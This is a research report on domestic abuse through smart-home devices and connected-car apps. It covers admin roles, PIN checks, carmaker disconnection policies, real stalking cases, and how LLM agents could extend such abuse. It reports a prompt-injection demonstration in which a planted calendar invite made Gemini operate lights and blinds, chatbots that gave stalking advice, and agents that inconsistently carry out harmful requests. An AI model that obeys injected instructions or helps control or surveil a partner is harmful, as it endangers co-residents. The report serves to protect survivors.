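Alshehri and his co-authors reviewed the research on abuse through smart homes and divided it into four phases: acquiring the devices, recognising the abuse, acting on it, and living apart afterwards. They argue that researchers had neglected the first phase, even though whoever configures a device gains power over everyone else who lives with it. One proposal is for the setup process to ask whether other people live in the home and to involve them. This works only if the person doing the setup, who may be the abuser,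 answers honestly.

Alshehri and colleagues also list five properties of an abuse-resistant device. It should protect people in every phase, show residents what it is doing, and give partners equal access by default. Its safety features should not intrude on the privacy of other households, and it should put safety ahead of convenience, for instance by ending a removed user's access immediately. The researchers did not build a device with these properties.

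Some of the aims conflict. A history that nobody can delete makes it harder for an abuser to change the heating and then deny it, but it could also show the abuser that the victim has been looking for help. The review calls for designs that work in all four phases, and suggests a mode that starts when a device detects signs of abuse. It does not specify what those signs would be or whether an abuser could prevent the mode from starting.

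As a more practical step, Freed and colleagues propose testing a product before it goes on sale for its "abusability", or how easily someone could use it to harm another person. A reviewer takes the abuser's point of view, works through the features and writes down each way of doing harm. This is similar to penetration testing, in which security testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, except that here the tester already has the password.

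Their example is an app that displays the user's recent locations on its welcome page. An abuser who picks up the phone would find this very useful, while the user probably already knows where they have been. The company could remove the feature and hardly anyone would miss it. If the company kept it, the review might still lead to a new privacy setting, or to a warning that support services could pass on.

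A thermostat is harder to make safe because the company cannot remove the feature that does the harm, as in Stephenson and colleagues' Intended Use cases. A reviewer could still log in as a former partner who has moved out and check how far they can change the temperature, and whether the people at home would find out and be able to undo it. It would be sensible to repeat the test with an agent connected, because the agent may let someone use the device in a way the app's designers never considered.

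### What has changed since

The platforms now offer more roles than they did when most of this research appeared. In 2018, He and colleagues found that the Nest thermostat gave an additional user either full control or none. In 2019, users of Samsung's SmartThings had to make other residents administrators or give them no account. An older page, Home Assistant's *Authentication*, warns that every account had the same access as the owner's. In December 2024, Google began rolling out its Member role to people in its preview programme, according to 9to5Google's *Google Home rolling out Admin and Member access levels* (2024).

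These changes help a household that wants to let a babysitter turn on the lights without giving them access to the cameras. PhoneArena reports that the old arrangement gave guests, housemates and children more control than many homes needed, and Home Assistant recommends its ordinary accounts to keep things safe for "kids and visitors". But the new roles mostly limit the people below the administrator. A partner who once had full use of the system could now be a Member who can't see its history. Apple's remote-control switch comes closest to a limit that would help someone at home, but the owner sets it for other people.

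### What an agent can reach

An agent that connects to Home Assistant uses the login of the person who connected it, so it has that person's permissions and no role of its own.

Language models have been able to operate devices through Home Assistant since May 2024. At first, Home Assistant (2024) gave them access to the same devices as its built-in voice assistant, which can reach only those on a list of "exposed" devices. The list is meant to prevent people from accidentally operating locks, garage doors and other sensitive devices by voice, according to Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist*. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* describes the list as empty until someone adds to it. But in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, a post on the software's forum, a user named Linwood reported that one of two door locks was on the list by default.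 This single report may reflect an older version of the software.

The list can also include scripts, which are stored sequences of actions. A model can call a script directly as a tool, and Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* describes this as more powerful than exposing a device.

An administrator decides which devices everyone else's agents can reach, because the list of those devices is in the system's settings, which ordinary users cannot open. The administrator's own agent isn't limited to the list, because it has administrator-only tools that can also reach everything else. By default, the connection includes tools that future integrations add, so an agent's reach can grow without anyone approving it again.

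Suppose both partners in a couple connect an agent, but only he is an administrator. Once he turns the feature on, her agent can use a connection limited to the devices he has exposed, so it can turn on the lights only if he has put them on the list. His agent can read the front door's history and tell him when she came home each day this week. Claude would ask him, not her, for permission before using the history tool.

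Google also lets only Admins share a home's devices and data with partner services. A lodger who isn't an Admin therefore can't connect an outside service to the whole house, but also has no say in what an Admin connects.

### What a PIN checks

Google Assistant can make two further checks before it carries out a command, and Google's *Secondary User Verification* explains how device makers add them. One is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user really wants to set the air conditioner to 28 degrees, which is a good way to catch a misheard command. The other requires the user to give a PIN.

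Google requires a PIN to unlock a door, open a door, garage, gate or window, turn a camera on or off, or disarm an alarm. Device makers can add a PIN or a yes-or-no question to other commands. Google requires neither for locking a door or changing the temperature, except for a yes-or-no question for air conditioners in Japan.

A PIN makes sense for a speaker that anyone within earshot can command. In an example from He and colleagues, a burglar asks a voice assistant through a cracked window to unlock the front door. The burglar doesn't know the PIN, so the door stays locked.

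Suppose a man installs a camera in the living room he shares with his partner. He chooses the PIN and makes her a Member of their Google home without permission to change settings. While at work, he asks the assistant on his phone to turn the camera on. The assistant sends the command to the camera maker's service, which responds with a request for the PIN. He types it in, and the assistant sends the command again with the PIN. The service checks the PIN, and the camera comes on.

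A correct PIN is good evidence that the man making a request is who he claims to be. But the check doesn't require anyone to consult the woman who lives with him, even when she is in the room.

When she notices the camera, she tells the speaker to turn it off, but the assistant now asks for a PIN she doesn't know. After too many wrong guesses, it directs her to the camera's own app, where she has no account. She can't turn the camera off in the Google Home app either, because he didn't give her the permission needed to turn cameras on and off there. She can still unplug it, though he will probably see that it has gone offline.

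If he had turned the bedroom down to 14°C instead, he would not have needed a PIN. The thermostat's maker could require a PIN, but he would know that too. If the maker added a yes-or-no question, it would also go to him.

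## Tracking and harassment through connected-car apps

In a home, whoever holds the administrator's account largely decides who can change the heating. A car has both an account and a title, the document that proves who owns it. The account and the title can be in different people's names, and the person who drives the car every day may be named on neither.

### What the apps can do

Many modern cars have their own mobile connection, which the manufacturer's app uses to reach the car remotely. Hill (2023), investigating these apps for the New York Times, reports that owners can check where the car is, lock or unlock it, and turn it on or off. Some apps also let owners set the heating or air conditioning before a drive, or sound the horn or switch on the lights to find the car in a crowded car park.

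Apps differ in how closely they follow a car. Tesla's app can request the car's live location. Audi's shows only where the car is parked, according to Audi's *How to Disconnect Remote Vehicle Access*, but that still reveals an address if the car is outside the same building every night. Audi's app also shows the mileage, so someone who checks it twice can work out how far the car went in between. It can send alerts about the car's speed or when the car crosses a geofence, a boundary set on a map. Genesis, Hyundai's luxury brand, lists a view from the car's cameras among its remote features in *Remote Location Access*.

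Like smart-home platforms, carmakers rank the people who use an account. Audi has a Key User and Secondary Users, while Rivian has a primary owner and invited drivers. Tesla allows each car only one owner account, to which up to five drivers can be added. If two people own a Tesla jointly, only one of them can have the owner account.

Adam Dodge, a former family lawyer who now teaches digital safety, told Hill that most victims he had talked to were "wholly unaware" that their car was connected to an app.

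### A Mercedes in her husband's name

Christine Dowdall, an estate agent in Louisiana, left her husband in September 2022 after a fight turned violent. She drove her Mercedes to her daughter's house, five hours away, and reported him to the police two days later. Then she began to see a message on the car's display about a location service called "mbrace". The second time it appeared, she photographed it, looked up the name and realised that her husband was tracking her. She had used the Mercedes app only to make loan payments.

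One night, when a woman was visiting a male friend, her husband sent the friend a thumbs-up emoji. According to the detective on the case, a nearby camera had recorded the husband's car.

Dowdall repeatedly asked Mercedes to remove her husband's access. The loan and the title were in his name because he had the better credit score, but she was making the payments. She also had a restraining order and had been granted sole use of the car during the divorce proceedings. Mercedes representatives told her that her husband was the customer and would keep his access. One of them said it was "not the first time" they had heard of something like this.

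The detective, Kelly Downey, contacted Mercedes more than a dozen times and told Hill that the company failed to respond to a search warrant. Downey eventually obtained records of the husband's internet activity, which contained evidence that he was using the app. The tracking in Dowdall's case is therefore better documented than in most, although Hill does not report a conviction. The husband died in late 2023. Mercedes said it did not comment on individual customers.

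In the end, Dowdall paid an independent mechanic $400 to disable the tracking. She also lost the car's navigation and its SOS button, which calls for help in an emergency. Such losses can be hard to avoid because the same equipment may handle both tracking and emergency calls. In a workshop bulletin, Mercedes-Benz warns that deactivating one of its communication modules leaves the car unable to make automatic or manual emergency calls. It also tells workshops to get legal clearance before deactivating the module.

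### A Tesla that both of them owned

The San Francisco case produced more records. Reuters' *An abused wife took on Tesla over tracking tech. She lost* draws on court filings, police reports, depositions and company emails, which identify the couple only by their initials.

A couple bought a Tesla Model X in January 2016. According to the woman's lawsuit, her husband made himself the administrator of the account and listed her as an additional driver, so she could not remove him without his password. They separated in August 2018. A family court judge later found that she had suffered repeated physical abuse, which the husband acknowledged, and sexual abuse, which he denied.

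Over the next several months, she said, she repeatedly returned to the car to find the doors open, the suspension on a different setting, or the car unable to charge. Hill, citing the legal complaint, adds that the lights and horn went off in a parking garage, and that the heating ran on hot days and the air conditioning on cold ones. The woman also said her husband had used the app to find her new home, which she had hoped to keep secret from him.

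She started asking Tesla in 2018 to provide the car's remote-access logs and end her husband's access. Staff at a service centre tried but failed to disconnect the car from the internet. A service manager then asked one of Tesla's senior lawyers what to do, and the lawyer said that the husband would first have to be removed from the car's title. Advocates for the woman had also sent Tesla's legal department two letters, which Tesla told the court it could not find.

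She later went to the police, visibly shaken, and said her husband was stalking her through the car in violation of a restraining order. She had found a metal baseball bat on the back seat, the one he had once used to threaten her. Sergeant David Radford asked Tesla for data weeks afterwards, in May 2020, but a service manager replied that the logs were available only within seven days of the events, and the investigation stalled.

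She sued her husband in 2020 and later added Tesla as a defendant, accusing it of negligence. Tesla argued that she had "no proof" beyond her own belief, and that the restraining order had never required the company to do anything. It also pointed out that the app could not do some of what she described, such as start songs with disturbing lyrics while she drove. Her husband denied tracking or harassing her through the car.

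Judge Curtis Karnow sided with Tesla in 2022. He wrote that both husband and wife had a right to use the technology, and that it was unclear how Tesla could tell whether the wife's allegations were true. He worried that "a jilted partner might fabricate misuse charges to punish the other", and that making carmakers liable would have very broad consequences. The wife settled with her husband in 2023 on undisclosed terms.

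So no court decided whether he had done what she said. The logs, which she had been requesting since 2018, might have settled the question. Tesla's lawyers also argued that the company could not monitor every owner's app for misuse, but she had asked it to remove one person's access to one car.

Another woman, Renée Izambard, told Reuters that her then-husband had tracked her through his Tesla app. She noticed because his comments showed he knew where she had been. Unlike the San Francisco woman, she could change the account settings herself, so she turned off the car's internet connection.

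### A Lexus in the garage

Before Dowdall's case, Detective Downey had dealt with a woman whose husband would start her Lexus in the garage in the middle of the night. Exhaust from a car running in a garage can also be dangerous. Downey asked the company to turn off the husband's access, but it did not, and the woman sold the car.

Hill describes the case in only two sentences and does not give the company's reason or say whose name was on the car's title. Toyota, which owns Lexus, has since said it has a documented process for removing access when a survivor of domestic abuse asks.

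Nobody knows how common such cases are. Reuters could not determine their scale, but a Tesla employee testified about at least one other case of stalking through the company's app. Several lawyers, private investigators and advocates also said they knew of similar cases but would not give details.

### Why a car is different from a house

Someone who moves out leaves the thermostat behind but takes the car, and the other person may still have access to it through the app. If they drive to a shelter, the app can reveal the shelter's location. Katie Ray-Jones, who runs the National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States, told Hill that shelters try to keep their locations confidential.

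Giving up the car can be worse, because the car may be the only way to leave. Malwarebytes' *Why car location tracking needs an overhaul* (2024) points out that people without housing have used cars as temporary shelter. Yenni Rivera, who works on domestic violence cases in California, said survivors repeatedly tell her that someone found them through their car and took it. She said this makes them wonder whether to go back, and that many do.

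Holding the car's title gives the other person a further advantage. A restraining order may require a husband to stay away from his wife, but it may not mention the company that runs his car app. The company can identify its customer from the title, which is much easier to check than an allegation of abuse. In early 2024 Mercedes told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, that it had little ability to confirm a request from anyone other than the owner or lessee, and so would need a court order, according to the FCC's *Supporting Survivors of Domestic and Sexual Violence* (2024).

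Dowdall already had a restraining order and sole use of the car. Perhaps Mercedes wanted an order that specifically covered the app, but this is unclear from Hill's account.

There is a real risk that someone will lie to a carmaker to get control of a car. Judge Karnow's argument is strongest when the company has only one partner's word against the other's, and much weaker when a court has already decided who should have the car, as in Dowdall's case. The San Francisco woman's case was between the two, because she had a restraining order but her husband was still a co-owner.

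Carmakers have recognised the danger of giving location data to an abuser. In 2021 their American trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which did not include Tesla, argued that California should not make them release such data in most cases, partly because an owner might ask for data about another person who drives the same car. Even if carmakers refused such a request, the owner could often see the car's location in the app.

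### What carmakers have changed

In January 2024 the head of the FCC wrote to nine carmakers to ask how they helped survivors. Their answers, reported in Communications Daily's *Rosenworcel Circulates Safe Connections Act Proposal for Connected Cars* (2024), varied widely. General Motors said it usually restricted an account within 24 hours of receiving proof of ownership or other supporting documents. Hyundai let only the primary owner cancel access, unless there was a legal order or an emergency. Nissan could disconnect a car but had no technical way to stop another owner from reconnecting it.

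By late 2026 many carmakers, at least in the United States, let survivors ask them to disconnect remote access to a car, and some states now require carmakers to offer this. Volkswagen's *How to Disconnect Remote Vehicle Access* asks people in Louisiana for a certified protective order or similar official document. They must also show that they own a share of the car, or that a court has given them exclusive use of it "regardless of ownership". Someone with Dowdall's court papers could probably apply to Volkswagen without being on the title. Mercedes-Benz also has a "Disconnect Remote Access" link on its American website.

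Volkswagen and Audi consider requests from people in states without such a law case by case, while Polestar offers the service nationwide, according to its *Disconnect Remote Vehicle Access*. Under Rivian's *How to Disconnect Remote Vehicle Access*, an abused driver can ask to have the primary owner removed, but only where state law or a legal order allows it. Survivors may also have to wait to make a request, since the phone line Genesis lists for them in *Protecting Your Privacy* is closed on Sundays.

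A switch inside the car is faster, and the driver doesn't have to prove anything to use it. In a Ford, the driver can turn off location sharing or the whole connection from the touchscreen. In a letter quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), Ford said that nobody can turn location sharing back on from the app, or reconnect the app without using the car's screen. General Motors lets any driver hide the car's location, whether or not they own the car. In cars from Lucid, an electric-car maker, turning off data sharing disconnects remote access without cancelling the account, according to Lucid's *Vehicle Connectivity in a Domestic Violence Situation*.

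Whether the other person finds out depends on the car and on the method.

| Carmaker | What the driver does | What the other user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | Turns off remote location in the car | No notification |
| Genesis | Removes the vehicle's owner | A notification that they no longer have access |
| Volkswagen | Does a factory reset | A confirmation email, which goes to every user on the account |
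| Volkswagen | Removes an additional user from the account | An email |
| Audi | Uses one of the self-service methods | In some cases, a notification |

Cutting off an abuser's access can provoke worse violence, as Freed and colleagues warned. Volkswagen's reset can alert the abuser a second time, because it cancels any paid subscriptions and refunds the card of whoever bought them. Genesis's switch is silent, but someone who regularly checks the car's location will notice that the app no longer shows it.

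The Genesis also doesn't alert the driver when somebody turns location back on, which a person could do with a minute in the car. A factory reset turns it back on too, so the same step that cuts off the other person's access in a Volkswagen could expose a Genesis driver's location.

Turning off location does not necessarily stop harassment of the kind in the Lexus case. Genesis's list of the features this disables includes the car finder and the camera view, but not remote start or the door locks. According to Honda's *Disconnect remote vehicle access*, a full disconnection will disable remote start and remote locking and unlocking, as well as the car's location.

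Some cars also alert the driver when someone is checking their location. Tesla shows an arrow on the central screen while an app is requesting the live location, and Honda displays a notification. The message about "mbrace" alerted Dowdall in a similar way, though she had to look up what it meant. An arrow would be even harder to understand for a driver who does not know that the car has an app.

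An in-car switch for turning off app access has a drawback for owners, because anyone who borrows the car can use it. John (2022) reported in *Tesla fixes vulnerability that allowed guest drivers to disable owner's mobile access* that in December 2022 Tesla stopped guest drivers from turning off the owner's app. This makes sense if the guest is a thief or a careless teenager, but it also took away one of the few ways a wife could cut off her husband's access herself when he has the owner's account.

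California now requires some carmakers to provide a switch that anyone in the car can use and that alerts nobody else. For existing cars that can receive the necessary software update, the requirement starts in July 2026, according to IAPP's *New state laws protect abuse survivors from misuse of vehicle connectivity*. Many older cars will probably never have the switch. The trade group says carmakers typically take five years to add new technology to a single range of vehicles, and up to ten to add it to all their cars.

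### Which agents can reach a car

To track or disturb someone remotely through their car, an agent needs a connection to the carmaker's remote service or to another system that can already reach the car, such as a Home Assistant set-up. Some agents, such as Meta's Muse, may be able to write the code for that connection themselves.

Tesla sets terms for outside software in its Fleet API Agreement (an API is a programming interface). On its account security page, Tesla also advises customers not to connect their accounts to unverified or unauthorised apps. This advice protects the account holder from strangers, so it doesn't help a driver whose partner holds the account and has chosen to connect an agent.

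It is unclear how many carmakers let general-purpose agents read a car's location or send it commands, or what they ask for beyond the owner's login and permission. If a login is enough, Mercedes would have treated an agent connected by Dowdall's husband the same way it treated him, because he was the customer.

A switch in the car that turns off location sharing could still help, since it works the same way whether a person or an AI agent is using the account. If Ford's app can't turn sharing back on, an agent using the same account shouldn't be able to either.

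## What changes when an agent carries out the commands

An agent that uses someone's account can only do what the account allows. In most of the homes and cars described so far, an abusive partner could send the same commands from an app. The agent takes over work the partner would otherwise do, such as finding the right device, choosing a setting, repeating the command the next day and interpreting data from the devices.

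As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of someone using a language-model agent to operate devices or a car against a partner, an ex-partner or anyone else in the household. The evidence about agents therefore comes from product documentation, tests in simulated homes and cases that involve AI in other ways. In this section, "shown" means that somebody has tested or documented a change, "likely" means that the change follows from how existing products work, and "conjectured" means that it is only plausible.

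### The cases that do involve AI

The AI section of eSafety's May 2026 guidance on connected devices and coercive control gives two examples of misuse. In one, researchers planted instructions in a calendar invitation that later made Google's Gemini turn off lights and open blinds. This shows that someone can disturb a home through a language model, but the researchers were playing outsiders who had to trick it, while a partner with a login can ask it directly to do these things. In the other example, Grok reportedly gave step-by-step advice when someone asked how to stalk an ex, but a person would still have had to do the stalking.

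Refuge has seen abusers use smart-home systems to control lights and heating, and AI tools to impersonate people or manipulate evidence. The News International's *Abusers increasingly use AI and smart devices to control victims, charity warns* presents these as separate methods and describes no case in which AI operated the devices.

In the court cases, people allegedly used AI for text and images. American prosecutors charged James Florence with cyberstalking in 2024 over a campaign that included altered photographs and chatbots posing as people, according to The Star's *US man used AI chatbots to cyberstalk women for 7 years* (2024). A later indictment accuses a Pittsburgh man of harassing 11 women. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says* reports that he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". OECD's *ChatGPT Cited in Stalking and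 Harassment Case Involving Multiple Women* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident because of the advice the chatbot allegedly gave him.

In April 2026 a Californian woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write clinical-looking psychological reports about her and had sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). In her complaint, quoted in The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, she argues that the volume and speed of the documents made this "qualitatively different from ordinary harassment". An agent might similarly let one person do more with devices for less effort, but none of these cases tests that.

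The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody is using agents this way. Google opened its platform to outside agents only in September 2026. Victims may also have no reason to mention AI to a caseworker, since a cold bedroom feels the same whether a person or an agent changed the thermostat.

### How well agents operate a home

Three groups of researchers have measured how well language models operate simulated homes.

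*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains about 170,000 instructions for 100 homes, each with at least 47 devices. Many can't be carried out because they name a device the home doesn't have or a function the device doesn't have. The best of 13 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, got 74.4% of the instructions right after seeing four examples, but only 38.5% of those that mixed possible and impossible actions. In one typical error, GPT-4o tried to turn up an air purifier in a storage room that didn't have one.

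*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home where temperature and humidity change gradually, as in a real one, and can speed up time to check whether a schedule worked. It tests 18 models on 600 tasks, half of them impossible. GPT-5.1 did best on most kinds of task, though it often took well over a minute.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in homes that range from small flats to a 31-room house with 135 devices. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, 85.2%. The models did worse in larger homes, where they had more devices to tell apart.

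| | Li and colleagues | Seo and colleagues | *SMH-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on direct commands | 83.8% (one device) | 88% | 95.3% |
| Best score on vague or implied requests | Not tested | 80% | 92% |
| Best score on schedules or automations | Not tested | 56–72%, depending on the type | 70.7% |
| Typical failures | Operating devices that don't exist; misreading a device's current state | Operating the wrong device; getting times wrong | Malformed commands; acting when the agent should have asked |

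The models came out between 2024 and early 2026, so current ones may well do better. The scoring is a more lasting limitation, because when a command is possible, an agent passes if it leaves the devices in the right state. An agent told to set an occupied bedroom to 14°C would pass if it complied and fail if it refused. *SMH-Bench* also fails an agent that changes a device the user didn't ask about, but its scoring doesn't cover effects on anyone in the room.

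### Less skill

The test scores and Homey's link to ChatGPT clearly show that agents reduce the skill needed to operate a home. Whether this leads to more abuse is conjecture, because abusers rarely needed much skill before.

*Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) describes a German survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services. They estimated that about half of the women who had come to them in the previous four weeks had experienced abuse involving technology. Most often, the abuser had signed in to the woman's accounts, used her phone or linked her messaging app to his own computer. Trackers and hidden monitoring software were much less common. These findings are estimates, and professionals already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply, but the findings fit what Freed and colleagues heard in New York. Levin (2026), in *After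 Tech Harm, Can AI Help Heal?*, reports that the abusers of people who seek help at a clinic in the United States are mostly "unsophisticated" and rely on physical proximity and personal knowledge.

An agent would make the most difference to someone who has access to the devices but has never learned to use them. Such a person can already ask a chatbot for instructions, but an agent would also carry them out. Encarni Iglesias, who runs a Spanish association for victims of digital violence, says that abusers used to look for YouTube tutorials. El Español's *Pueden llegar a vigilarte por el comedero de tu mascota* (2026) adds that asking an AI would now be enough, though it doesn't describe a specific case.

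### Less attention

The man in the web study who used music and flickering lights to disturb his former partner's nights had to stay awake too if he did it by hand. An automation could do it while he slept and repeat it the next night.

People could build automations like this long before language models, but now one sentence may be enough. This probably reduces the attention an abuser needs to give, since the products already exist, but nobody has documented it. Someone who has to press a button every time might also eventually calm down or lose interest, whereas a rule made in anger keeps running, though this is conjecture.

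Agents also perform worst on automations. When an agent sends a direct command that fails, it gets an error message and can try again. Seo and colleagues found that more than 40% of the successes on direct commands came after such an error. When an agent stores a schedule, it learns only that the schedule has been saved, as on real platforms. Prompting the agent to check its own schedules fixed at most 18.5% of the failures in the reported categories. When the researchers told it that the commands had failed, it recovered in 55–67% of cases.

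This unreliability may not protect a co-resident. A rule that plays music at the wrong hour or in the wrong room still wakes somebody up. The agent gets no feedback and the requester may be asleep, so the co-resident could be the only person who knows anything happened.

Some products also limit what an agent can automate, as Google's server did for outside agents when it launched. In March 2026, even Google's own assistant could not build a rule that starts when the security system is armed, and people had to create it by hand in the app's editor, according to *Google releases update for its Home app, improves Gemini-powered commands* (Shrivastava, 2026).

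### One account from many devices

Working out someone's movements from garage-door and alarm notifications takes patience, and reviewing hours of camera footage takes even more. A person who lives with a camera may have a little privacy because nobody has time to watch everything it records.

Search takes away much of that privacy. Subscribers to Google's advanced home plan could already search recorded camera events, and in March 2026 Google extended this to live video, Shrivastava reports. The same update made the history of one smart lock available in the Google Home app. Since September, outside agents have also been able to read a home's event history. These features show that the records can be combined, and some controlling partners will probably do so because it gives them faster answers to questions they already ask.

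The closest real account involves phone calls and diaries instead of home devices. In *Chapter One*, a survivor writing as jessmaeve describes a partner of 23 years who made her give friends and family a number on which he recorded and transcribed every call. He gave the transcripts to ChatGPT for "tone analysis", built a custom model to go through her journals and poems, and compared the results with logs. If two dates didn't match, he treated the mismatch as proof against her. The account shows how a suspicious partner can treat a machine's summary as proof of guilt, though it comes from one person and is uncorroborated.

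Domestic workers described a milder version of this pressure to He and colleagues. One said that an AI camera seemed to be "watching what kind of person I am, not just what I do". Others worried that missing an alert or moving out of frame would look like laziness, and one found AI monitoring harder to argue with in a dispute about her work. Many of the workers said footage could also help them by showing that they had done their job well, although they would need the employer to let them see it.

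The summary can also be wrong, and a false report that she went out at nine could put her in danger. In *SMH-Bench*, the best models correctly answered 95% of questions about the state of a simulated home. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for questions about a person's movements.

### When the agent chooses the means

People often give an agent a goal without saying how to reach it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that vague instructions give an agent more discretion. The benchmarks show that agents can use this discretion well when the goal is comfort. For example, if someone says the living room feels sticky, a good agent checks the humidity and turns on a dehumidifier. We can only guess what an agent would do with a goal about another person.

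Suppose a man is away for work and wants his partner to stay in tonight. Without an agent, he has to make every decision himself. He could phone and ask her. To check on her, he has to open the doorbell app, then open it again an hour later. To interfere, he has to pick a device, open its app and send a command, and if she undoes it, he has to notice and send it again. The checking and interference stop if he gets tired, is busy or reconsiders.

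With an agent, he can type "make sure she stays in tonight". The agent first has to work out what he means. She may be ill, a storm may be coming, or he may have planned a surprise. He might want the agent to send her a reminder, order dinner, tell him if the front door opens, or stop her from leaving. This is the agent's first chance to stop, by asking what he means or by refusing to control another adult, but it may do neither. In *SMH-Bench*, choosing wrongly between acting and asking was one of the main errors of a model that had to answer without first inspecting the home.

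If the agent goes ahead, it has to find a way to do what he asked. It may lack the tools, for example because the household has never given it access to the door sensor or the lock. If it has access, it could choose something fairly mild, such as a notification, or something severe, since he didn't specify either.

The agent then prepares a tool call, and the app may ask him to approve it, unless he has already chosen to always allow that tool. The request gives him a useful chance to stop, because his vague sentence has become a specific action, such as locking the front door. The action might shock him, but he might also approve it.

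Next, the platform could block the command. Google doesn't let outside agents unlock doors, but its PIN rule for its own assistant covers unlocking but not locking. If the command reaches the lock, she can still leave as long as the door opens by hand from the inside.

The request covers the whole night, so the agent also has to keep going. If it receives no further information about the home, as is the default with Hermes, it could stop after one action. If events arrive, each one gives the model a chance to reconsider. It might notice that she has tried the door three times and ask him what is going on, whereas a stored rule would run again.

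With the agent, he may make only one or two decisions over the evening, instead of the many small ones he would have made by hand. The process could stop at any of these points, but she controls only the door handle.

### "The AI did it"

People who abuse others through devices already deny it, as Lynda's partner did when she found the cameras. With an agent, they can also say that the agent did it. After a vague request, that may even be partly true, as in the example, where the man never mentioned the lock. No published case shows anyone using this excuse, so it is conjecture that agents make denial easier.

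It can be unclear whose decision an agent's action was, according to *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how assistants built for one user affect other people. Agents also make real mistakes in other people's rooms. Seo and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, when asked to warm a kitchen with a heat pump that didn't exist, turned on the one in the living room. Someone sitting in an overheated living room could be hearing the truth when told that the AI got it wrong. The more often that explanation is true, the easier it is to believe when someone gives it falsely.

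The excuse could also backfire, because a saved conversation with the agent might contain the reason for a command in the requester's own words. A thermostat's history may show that the target dropped to 14°C at two in the morning, but not why. The co-resident could use the conversation only if they knew it existed and could get it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined about AI agents, but these items rarely gave the people affected notice or a way to challenge what the agent had done.

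### What an agent can do for the person affected

A thermostat app accepts any temperature in its range, but an agent reads the request first and can refuse it, for example if a man writes that he wants the bedroom cold because his partner answered back.

Agents sometimes refuse harmful requests, but not consistently. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven models 400 harmful requests, which included privacy violations, financial fraud and unauthorised access. Across all the requests combined, every model was more likely to act safely after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start of a conversation. An agent could therefore refuse a request late in one chat and carry it out at the start of a new one.

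A requester can also hide the reason for a request, or give up on the agent and use the app. An agent's refusal therefore won't stop someone who knows the app well. It could work better against someone who can't set up the devices without the agent, who is also the person agents would most help to cause harm.

Training can make models better at declining requests. Seo and colleagues trained two models on 204 successful runs, and the models' success rate at recognising impossible requests rose by up to 26 percentage points. But a connected home can carry out a request to chill an occupied bedroom, so a model would need to learn a different reason to decline it.

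Agents could also help people understand the home they live in. The survivor whose partner still had access to the video doorbell had to search the settings to find out. An agent that could read the list of people with access could answer "who can see this doorbell?" directly. It could also explain in plain language when the heating changed and, if the platform records it, which account changed it. Agents can probably help in this way, since reading device states is among the things they do best, but nobody appears to have tested this with people in the survivor's position.

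An agent can only look up what its user is allowed to see. It would help an administrator who finds the app confusing a lot, but someone whose partner has made her an ordinary member might learn very little from it.

Asking who has access could itself be risky. Speakers can keep voice histories, as some of the domestic workers discovered, so her partner might find the question. He may also notice if she removes him from the list. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* advises people to plan for their safety before they change anything.

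General advice from chatbots also has problems. Researchers have begun to assess it, as in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026). Julio Poveda of the University of Maryland and his colleagues examined 36 chatbots made for survivors of domestic violence. Levin reports that only a handful had privacy policies and that some saved conversations without clearly disclosing it. Some also failed to ask follow-up questions, which matters when the right advice depends on whether the abuser still lives in the house. Thomas Ristenpart, who co-founded a clinic for victims of technology-facilitated abuse, worries that a chatbot could give wrong advice that sounds authoritative and undermine the social worker who knows the case.

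## Telling an abusive command from an ordinary household request

A person who tells an agent to lock the front door may be going to bed or may be trying to keep a partner in the house. The agent sends the same tool call either way. To tell the two cases apart, it needs information beyond the command, and much of that can come only from the person who gave the command.

Agents' instructions often address unclear requests, which is a different problem from recognizing abusive ones. The prompt in *SMH-Bench* instructs a model to act at once if the context points to one device, one function and one setting, and otherwise to ask a single question. In a house with one front door, a request to lock it is clear, so a model following the prompt would comply.

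The simulated smart home in Sun and colleagues' safety tests has six tools, for jobs such as setting a device, making a schedule or viewing a camera. The same tools serve both ordinary tasks, such as scheduling the porch lights, and harmful ones, such as harassing a former partner through access the requester still has or deliberately disturbing a house guest.

### What an agent could look for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants the model to behave. When a request could cause harm, Claude should consider, among other things, how likely and how reversible the harm is, whether anyone consented to it and how vulnerable the people involved are. The abuse cases suggest more specific signals. The table separates signals an agent could observe, if it can read the home's sensors and history, from those somebody would have to tell it about.

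| Signal | What the agent could observe | What somebody would have to tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Who the command affects, and whether they are present | The device's room; movement; whose phone is at home | Who sleeps in that room; who is there without a phone |
| Whether they agreed | Nothing, unless they use the agent too | That they agreed, and whether they felt able to refuse |
| Concealment | A request to hide a notification or delete a record | Why the requester wants to hide it |
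| Removal of their override | A command that locks a dial or removes someone's access | Whether they have another way to undo the change |
| Repetition | Earlier commands, if the agent can read the history | What happened outside the system |
| Timing tied to their movements | Commands or automations that follow someone's arrivals and departures | Whether that person wanted this |
| Stated purpose | Nothing | All of it |
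| Reversibility | Whether another command would restore the earlier setting | What the person lost in the meantime |

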